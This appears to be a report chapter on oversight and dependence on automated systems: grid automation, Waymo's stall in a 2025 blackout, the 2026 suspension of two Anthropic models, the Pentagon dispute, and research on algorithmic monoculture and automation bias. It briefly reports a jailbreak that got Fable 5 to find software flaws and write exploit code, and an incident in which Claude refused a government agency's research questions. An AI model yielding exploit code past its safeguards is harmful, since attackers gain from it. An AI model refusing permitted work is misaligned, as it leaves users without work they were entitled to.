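Operators have less time to step in when software acts directly. If a transmission line is carrying too much current and will overheat in 15 minutes, software can recommend cutting the output of a nearby wind farm, and the operator has time to check the forecast, phone the wind farm and perhaps choose another solution. But if a power station fails without warning, software may have to make a large battery release power within half a second, when the operator has hardly seen the alarm. She can only set limits beforehand on how much power the battery may release and when the software may run, or switch the software off afterwards.

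Fast automation does not have to take control away from people. Grids have long used protective relays, devices that disconnect a short-circuited line in about a tenth of a second. Without them, a fault could destroy equipment and leave operators with far fewer choices. But a relay follows a rule that engineers chose and can test, such as a limit on the current, while a model trained on past data may respond to an unusual event in a way nobody expected.

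A compromise is to let software act alone except in uncertain cases, which it refers to a person. A few employees can then supervise many machines, as long as the machines don't all refer cases at the same time.

### Why Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco

Mission Local (2025) reports that about a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo runs hundreds of driverless taxis there and had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes sends the company a request for confirmation before it crosses. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that Waymo fell behind in answering them. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

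A queue like this can grow quickly even when a company is only slightly short of staff. Suppose ten employees can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20, and 25 requests arrive every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. Cars stuck behind it may then need help too.

Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move one particular car before they can free the rest, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

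Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, report that Waymo cars blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, got in the way of emergency vehicles. Most of the people stuck behind them had not chosen to use Waymo that evening. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home. But Waymo has an interest in saying so, and its account includes no estimate of the delay its cars caused.

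Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending the service. It told its cars to pull over, brought them back to their depots in waves, and returned the fleet to the roads by Sunday afternoon. The city could direct traffic, but it needed Waymo to send instructions to the whole fleet.

Waymo then began an update that gives its cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans with the city. The company says the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked during smaller outages. With fewer checks, cars will spend less time waiting but will cross more intersections without a person's approval.

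The update may not prepare Waymo for a different emergency. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might block roads and cut phone networks as well as power, so more cars would need help but fewer could send a request. In a drill, a regulator could have the whole fleet request help at once and measure how long the last car waits.

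### How two AI models disappeared in one evening

Waymo's cars stalled because its own system could not cope, but a working AI system can also be withdrawn because a government objects to it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and fix security flaws.

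At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, required a government licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

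The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", so customers who had bought access through Amazon lost it too. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

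Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on Lutnick's letter to the company. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports could be right if he named a danger without explaining why these two models posed it.

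The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same and that the technique produced only routine defensive work. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order, saying some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation" (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

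Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is directly relevant to the government's case, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a product to sell. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The public had little chance to judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not disclosed the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how people normally use these models. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models,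 but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government had a case for acting quickly, because if it was right about the danger, hostile users could have exploited the models during a long public review. But a sudden order, like a bank's freeze on an account, is easier to defend if those it affects soon get a hearing. Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day, while customers could do little more than write open letters.

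Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations that, in Anthropic's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 organisations. Lutnick could change the list at any time, so the government was now deciding which power companies or banks could use a private company's product.

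Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

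When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in early June therefore had reason to test it again in July.

### What did customers lose?

The best-documented losses were in cybersecurity. Many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and the suspension cut that work short, according to Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives complained to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Axios reports that the loss also weakened the cyber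 capabilities of organisations in allied countries.

None of these accounts describes a hospital, bank or power company that had to reduce its services. Such cases may exist, but institutions' use of AI alone doesn't prove it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and many customers could presumably switch to Opus 4.8. Customers whose software automatically adopts the newest model were most at risk of an interruption, as National Law Review warned at the time.

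Delayed security work can also do harm much later, if an attacker finds a flaw that defenders would otherwise have fixed in June. Investigators may never connect the attack with the suspension. To estimate the loss, the organisations that used Mythos 5 could compare how many serious flaws they fixed per week before, during and after the suspension.

### When the government is the customer

Earlier in 2026, the American government had tried to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024 and wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes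 possible. The Pentagon did not want any supplier to have a veto over it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The first threat treated Claude as dangerous to national security, and the second as essential.

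Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately. Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Unlike an ordinary customer leaving a supplier, the government tried to make other companies leave too.

The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, giving itself more time than Anthropic's customers would get in June. Anthropic called this contradictory because the Pentagon was relying on a product it had called a risk. The requirement also suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately.

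Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law.

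ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies might now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

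In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought it was likely to agree (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Both courts considered how much control a supplier keeps after delivery. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the model is running in a national security system. The company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or enforce its restrictions by technical means, so those restrictions exist only in the contract. The appeals court focused on how Anthropic designs Claude. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under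 FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges found it reasonable to worry about a refusal during a military operation.

Lin's ruling describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military operation. But, like the shop chatbot that refused questions about cleaning products, it shows that a public body should test a model's safeguards on its own work before using the model.

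### What makes a replacement possible?

The right replacement depends on who has withdrawn the AI. In June a customer could move to Opus 4.8 because the order named only two models. A contractor that the Pentagon had told to stop using any Anthropic product in its defence work needed another company's model. A European water company that fears new American export controls may need a model that it can run on its own computers, with backup power to keep it working in a blackout.

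By May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, was calling it irresponsible to rely on a single AI partner (Jain (2026), in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*). The Pentagon made deals with several other companies. Most institutions have far less money and bargaining power. Two vendors may also turn out to depend on the same company, as with the banks that share a few technology suppliers.

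A hypothetical water company receives 900 leak reports a day. An AI model reads them and decides which ones need a repair crew immediately. One Friday evening, the model's supplier disables it.

A second model will help only if the company has already tested it. The company could give both models 1,000 old reports, 100 of which turned out to describe burst mains. If the usual model recognises 95 of the bursts and the second recognises 88, the company can decide in advance whether to accept missing seven more of every 100 bursts for a week or have an employee reread the reports that the second model marks as minor. National Law Review adds that a company should check whether the replacement complies with its data-handling rules and its promises to its own customers. The company should also look for older software that might still send requests to the suspended model.

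The company will need its data in a form that another system can read. This includes the reports, the instructions it wrote for the model, and the corrections its employees have made over the years. If these exist only on the supplier's platform, the company could lose them along with the model. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude, but a small customer can't count on such help unless its contract or the law requires it.

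Running a model locally would protect the company from a supplier that cuts off remote access. But the company would have to pay for computers and for people to maintain and secure the model, and it might have to accept a less capable model than the best remote ones. The supplier would also still have some influence, because it could refuse to provide the next version or limit how customers may use the current one.

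Finally, the company needs fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and equipment to carry on without the AI system. If an employee can sort 15 reports an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour day, the company needs eight people to keep up with 900 a day. If only three employees still know how to sort them, 540 reports will go unread on the first day. They could start with reports that mention flooding or come from hospitals, but a report that describes a burst main as "a damp patch" might wait until Monday.

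Keeping eight full-time employees for an emergency would cancel much of the saving from AI. The company could instead train five people from other departments and have them practise twice a year. It could test the arrangement on a quiet day by hiding the model's answers from staff and having them sort the reports themselves. The model would keep running in the background in case they missed a burst main.

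## Does a shared algorithm shut out the same people everywhere?

A water company that loses one model can keep working if it has a second in reserve. People who depend on institutions need a similar backup, so that if one lender or employer turns them down, another can decide differently. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, could take away that second chance. At worst, it leads to systemic rejection, in which a person is turned down everywhere she applies. Jain and colleagues see the concern about monoculture as a concern about severe bottlenecks in Fishkin's sense.

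Much of the evidence comes from hiring, and public bodies and banks are employers too. By May 2023, eight of the ten largest American federal agencies and more than 60 of the country's 100 largest companies used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unusual event, such as the disease in the common comparison of monoculture to a field of identical crops that a single disease can wipe out. In the paper's two-firm model, each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate shared ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

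Suppose two clinics each need a nurse and three people apply. Ana is excellent, and the other two are equally mediocre. Each clinic's own method ranks Ana first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and third 20 percent. The shared algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent.

If each clinic uses its own method, the first to hire has a 50 percent chance of choosing Ana. If it chooses someone else, the second clinic has a 65 percent chance of ranking Ana above the one remaining rival. That is the 50 percent chance that it ranks her first, plus half of the 30 percent chance that it ranks her second, because half the time the first clinic has already hired the person ranked above her. Overall, Ana has an 82.5 percent chance of being hired. If both clinics use the algorithm, the second repeats the first one's mistakes, so neither hires Ana when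 the algorithm ranks her third.

| Methods used | Clinic 1 hires Ana | Clinic 2 hires Ana | Either clinic hires Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| Clinic 1 uses the shared algorithm, Clinic 2 its own | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both use the shared algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Clinic 1 gains by switching to the algorithm. Its switch reduces Clinic 2's chance of hiring Ana to 38 percent, so Clinic 2 switches too, which raises its chance to 40 percent. Both clinics are now worse off than when they started, but neither can improve its chances by switching back alone. Ana is also less likely to get a job.

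The clinics lose out only because the algorithm is not much better than their own methods. If it ranked Ana third 2 percent of the time, sharing it would get her hired 98 percent of the time. But Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own methods are, some more accurate shared algorithm can create this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when the rival that hires before it is less accurate.

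Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in one well-known model sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The loss can also be small. It was about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples and well under 1 percent in another, which had three firms. Firms might not notice a loss that small for years. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later result showing that if firms can freely choose between shared and independent methods, the total value of their hires is at least half of what it could have been.

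### Do shared components lead to shared failures?

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured how good the hired people were, but rejected applicants worry about whether the next employer will reject them too. This could happen even if employers used different algorithms built from the same materials.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that decision-makers' systems will tend to fail the same people if the systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They divided the percentage of people whom every system failed by the percentage expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two models each misjudge 10 percent of people and their failures are independent, we would expect both to misjudge the same 1 percent. If both in fact misjudge the same 3 percent,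 the ratio is 3.

The researchers trained simple models on datasets that included German credit records and American census data. Within each dataset, some models learned from the same people's records and others from different people's. Models trained on the same records generally made mistakes about the same people more often than models trained on different records, although there were exceptions. Both groups had nearly identical error rates, so a regulator who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. Checking for racial bias might not have revealed it either, because the errors overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups.

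The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on the same foundation model, contrary to the hypothesis. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the foundation model's broader training data kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. In tests on text, failures coincided most when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output.

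Two banks that rent the same foundation model therefore won't necessarily refuse the same customers, and how much each bank adapts the model may affect how often they do. But these experiments are an imperfect guide to lending, because the models in each test predicted different things about people, such as whether they had a job or whether they had health insurance. Competing lenders all predict whether an applicant will repay.

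### What happened to 3.4 million job applicants

Several of the same researchers later studied real decisions by pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data but could not block or change the findings.

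Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, a position's model recommends 58 percent of applicants.

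pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and uses them again if she applies for another job through its platform. Each employer usually has its own model, but one bad afternoon at the games can count against her with all of them for most of a year. Some employers used exactly the same model, though few people applied to two of them.

Ten percent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendations, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The figure for four positions is more reliable because it is based on nearly 36,000 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent amounts to about 20 people.

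Some people would be rejected everywhere through bad luck alone. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a baseline that keeps each position's actual rejection rate but assumes that rejection from one position does not make rejection from another more likely. If every position rejected 42 percent of applicants, for instance, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 2 in 10,000 of those who applied to ten. The study's own calculation is more complicated because rejection rates varied between positions. The actual rate of systemic rejection was significantly above the baseline however many applications people made.

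The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. These companies used a mixture of screening methods, and their decisions matched what would be expected if each company had decided independently. About three-quarters of the applications got no response, but only about 3 percent of the fictitious applicants who applied ten times got no response from any company. The rate of rejection by every employer was slightly higher among people who applied ten times to employers that used pymetrics, even though its models passed more than half of all applicants.

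This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor. The economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so nobody was an obviously bad choice. Real applicants differ, and some whom pymetrics never recommended might also have been rejected by ten unconnected recruiters. The data contain no independent measure of applicants' suitability, so they can't show how many systemic rejections were mistakes.

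### Would applying more widely help?

The people who failed everywhere may have been applying for the wrong jobs. To find out, the researchers chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models, which produced results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 passed at least 52 models.

Since nobody can apply for every job, the researchers then assumed that each person would apply more widely, but only where the model had assessed some of the same applicants as the models she had already faced. She would need 25 applications to reduce her chance of getting no recommendation to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The average person in the data had made 1.24 applications through pymetrics. Someone with children and two part-time jobs may struggle to make 25 applications rather than 10, and a recommendation only gets her application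 to a recruiter.

The study counts applicants as rejected if pymetrics did not recommend them, because the researchers don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired. The average position attracted about 2,400 applications, so recruiters probably ignored most people without a recommendation. In earlier research on smaller groups of applicants, however, recruiters sometimes shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking. If that happened here, the algorithms shut out fewer than 4 percent of those who applied ten times. But employers could also reject people whom pymetrics had recommended, so more than 4 percent may have received ten rejections. Some people who were rejected ten times may also have found work with an employer that did not use pymetrics.

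### Racial disparities that an average can hide

In the United States, a hiring test may prompt an investigation if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants 52.5 percent of the time and white applicants 58.3 percent of the time. The ratio is about 0.9, so the results looked acceptable by this standard.

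When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11 percent of positions with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and about 5 percent did for Asian applicants. These positions received roughly 26 percent of applications from Black people and 15 percent of applications from Asian people. The overall average hid these disparities, as it would if a vendor recommended only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs.

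pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games did not ask about race. The disparities are not proof of illegal discrimination, which depends partly on whether the employer could have used a fairer test that worked as well. They also concern one position at a time, so they do not show that Black applicants were more likely to fail everywhere. About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers think the real number of affected applications is probably higher.

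### Do different suppliers make different mistakes?

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this may help less than one would expect. The paper examined how 71 language models had answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random.

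Some shared mistakes are to be expected, because one wrong answer may be more plausible than the others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, buying from a second supplier may therefore offer less protection against a shared error.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were probably poorly qualified, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people the models wrongly excluded.

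*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that much of the agreement between models appears late in training. The researchers gave ten language models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which candidate to interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The rate of systemic exclusion rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it.

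Post-training also made the models better at choosing people whose skills and experience fitted the job, so they may have agreed more partly because they were choosing suitable candidates. But it made them 3.6 percent less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because of age. The models were relatively small and the candidates were fictitious, so real employers' exclusion rates could be quite different.

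Human prejudice can vary more between firms than the bias of a shared algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues report that in the experiment with fictitious applications, 21 percent of the firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who met prejudice at one firm therefore had a reasonable chance of fairer treatment at another. An older applicant might not have that chance if every firm used a model with the same bias against older people.

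### If jobs are fixed in number, someone still misses out

Varied algorithms do not create extra jobs, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, but they can change who misses out.

Imagine that two firms each hire one of three candidates, Amir, Beth and Carla. If both firms rank them in that order, Amir and Beth get jobs and Carla does not, whichever firm hires first. Now suppose Firm 1 keeps this ranking but Firm 2 ranks them Amir, Carla, Beth. If Firm 1 goes first, it hires Amir and Firm 2 hires Carla, so Beth misses out. If Firm 2 goes first, it hires Amir and Firm 1 hires Beth, so Carla misses out.

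If nobody knows in advance how the algorithms will rank people, Carla has a one-third chance of missing out under either system. She misses out under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings.

Using different algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people miss out each time, either. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates Amir, Beth, Carla and Firm 2 ranks them in reverse, Amir and Carla get the jobs. Beth misses out although she is second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, she misses out again.

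Sharing an algorithm could raise or lower the risk that a whole social group is shut out. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would shut that group out completely, while using several might give each group a chance somewhere. But if no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, while several different ones still could by chance.

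This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment. An employer that did not see one applicant's file probably hired someone else, so the systemic rejections at pymetrics may not have reduced how many people had jobs. Concentrated influence is still a concern, because the power to decide who misses out is considerable.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether variety gives people more agency. Suppose half of all colleges accept only one entrance exam and the other half accept only another. A student with enough time and money can prepare for both and apply everywhere. If every college accepts both exams, students who can prepare for only one can also apply everywhere, and the better-off student loses her advantage. Similarly, varied hiring algorithms favor people who can send many applications, and those people tend to be wealthier.

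Even if an applicant can improve at what a shared algorithm measures, she has to be assessed again to benefit. Someone who did badly in the pymetrics games generally had to wait 330 days to play them again.

### Loans are not quite like jobs

The reply is weaker when the number of successful applicants can change. Suppose 100 people apply to two lenders, and each lender rejects 40 of them. If both use the same rule, they reject the same 40 people, who get no loan. If their decisions are independent, each lender accepts 60 percent of the people the other rejects, so only 16 people get no loan and 24 more can borrow. Real lenders' decisions usually overlap because they look at much the same debts and incomes, so the number without a loan would probably fall between 16 and 40.

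Hedden and Raghavan argue that lending is roughly like hiring, since lenders have a limited amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. If the two lenders had money for only 60 loans in total, they would have to be stricter, each rejecting about 63 percent of applicants, and 40 people would again miss out. The outcome depends on whether lenders can raise more money when they find more customers they trust. A large bank may find that easy, while a small credit union may already be lending as much as it can.

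Public benefits are even less like jobs, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money. If several agencies rely on the same mistaken fraud flag and refuse to pay Joan, no other claimant gets her benefits instead.

More approvals are not always good for borrowers. Each of the 24 extra people in the example was approved by one lender and refused by the other, and some of those refusals may have been right. If 6 of the 24 cannot repay, they may end up with fees, debts and worse credit records that they would have avoided if both lenders had refused them. The other 18 get loans they can afford. To judge whether the independent rules were better, a regulator would have to track what happened to the borrowers as well as count the approvals.

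### What an ensemble could and could not fix

Another option is an ensemble, a single system that combines several algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan note that an ensemble can use all the information that separate algorithms would have had, which could prevent the loss of quality in the 2021 model. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers that shared an ensemble made the best hires, followed closely by those with separate algorithms. Employers that shared an ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse.

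An ensemble might also make up for some of what shared algorithms fail to learn. If every lender uses a model that underestimates how likely plumbers are to repay, few plumbers will get loans, and the lenders will have little chance to discover the mistake. With separate models, one lender might lend to plumbers and find out that they repay. Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of learning perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. When they simulated 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms led to better choices than an ordinary shared one, and a shared ensemble did better still. But they assumed that each firm could see how well the other firms' employees performed, which real firms rarely can.

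For an individual, an ensemble can be better or worse than separate models. Suppose four lenders' models give Joan scores of 610, 620, 640 and 650, and the cut-off for a loan is 620. If all four lenders used the first model, they would all refuse her. If they shared an ensemble that averaged the four scores, they would all approve her, because her average is 630. Another applicant scores 590, 600, 605 and 625. One lender would approve him if they used separate models, but all four would refuse him if they shared the ensemble, because his average is 605. That refusal may well be correct, but unless the lenders leave some decisions to chance, he has no other lender to try.

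An ensemble also cannot remove a mistake that all its models make. If all four overestimate the risk of lending to people with irregular incomes, their average will too. Kim and colleagues found similar errors across language models, which suggests that this could be a common problem for ensembles of them.

Ensembles may also be impractical. Somebody has to keep gathering data and building separate models, which removes much of the saving from sharing one. Hedden and Raghavan observe that an ensemble of hiring managers would mean asking every manager about each candidate, which could defeat the purpose of automating the decision. Whoever ran an ensemble for lenders would also choose how much weight to give each model, and could change the answer an applicant got from every lender at once by changing the weights.

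## Does a human reviewer keep people in control?

Joan could still get different answers from twelve lenders that share a credit model if each has a loan officer who is able and willing to disagree with the model. To review a recommendation properly, an officer needs enough time to study the application, relevant information beyond the recommendation, and the competence to judge both. She also needs the authority to disagree, and her employer must not penalise her for doing so.

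Institutions often meet some of these conditions but not others. The coordinators who used nH Predict were mostly nurses and therapists, but they reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays differed too much from its predictions. Dutch officials checked parents' documents by hand but had no authority over the rule that turned a small shortfall into a huge debt.

### How many mistakes does review remove?

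Suppose a benefits office's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If the reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, they correct 15 and let 35 through.

Reviewers will also reverse some recommendations that were correct. If they do this to 2 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, they add 19 errors, and the office ends up with 54 wrong decisions instead of 50. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if they reverse fewer than 15 correct recommendations, or about 1.6 percent.

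Claimants might be better off even with 54 errors, because some errors matter more than others. The 15 that the reviewers corrected might otherwise have cost families their rent money, while the 19 they added might be overpayments of $20 each.

A second reviewer who also caught 30 percent of errors would find 10 or 11 of the remaining 35, if she was as likely to spot those as any others. But the errors the first reviewer missed are probably the more convincing ones, so the second may well find fewer.

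### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead a reviewer to approve a mistaken refusal, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm.

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, measured as deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None of the three found automation bias, but people may still trust advice from both sources too much.

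Participants in the second experiment did show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment, who took part shortly after the Dutch benefits scandal, did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade.

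Selective adherence would make review less useful to some people than to others. Suppose 25 of the benefits office's 50 errors harm people from a minority and 25 harm other people. If reviewers catch 5 of the errors against the minority and 10 of the rest, they still catch 30 percent overall, but they miss 20 errors against the minority and 15 against other people.

Medical experiments give stronger evidence that wrong advice from AI can mislead professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three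 of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Three of the six recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so if those errors didn't affect the other three diagnoses, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong.

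Automation bias may not explain all of this gap. The trial had no group without AI, so the first group may have scored higher partly because good advice helped them. Physicians who rejected a wrong recommendation but could not reach the right diagnosis on their own would also have lowered the second group's score.

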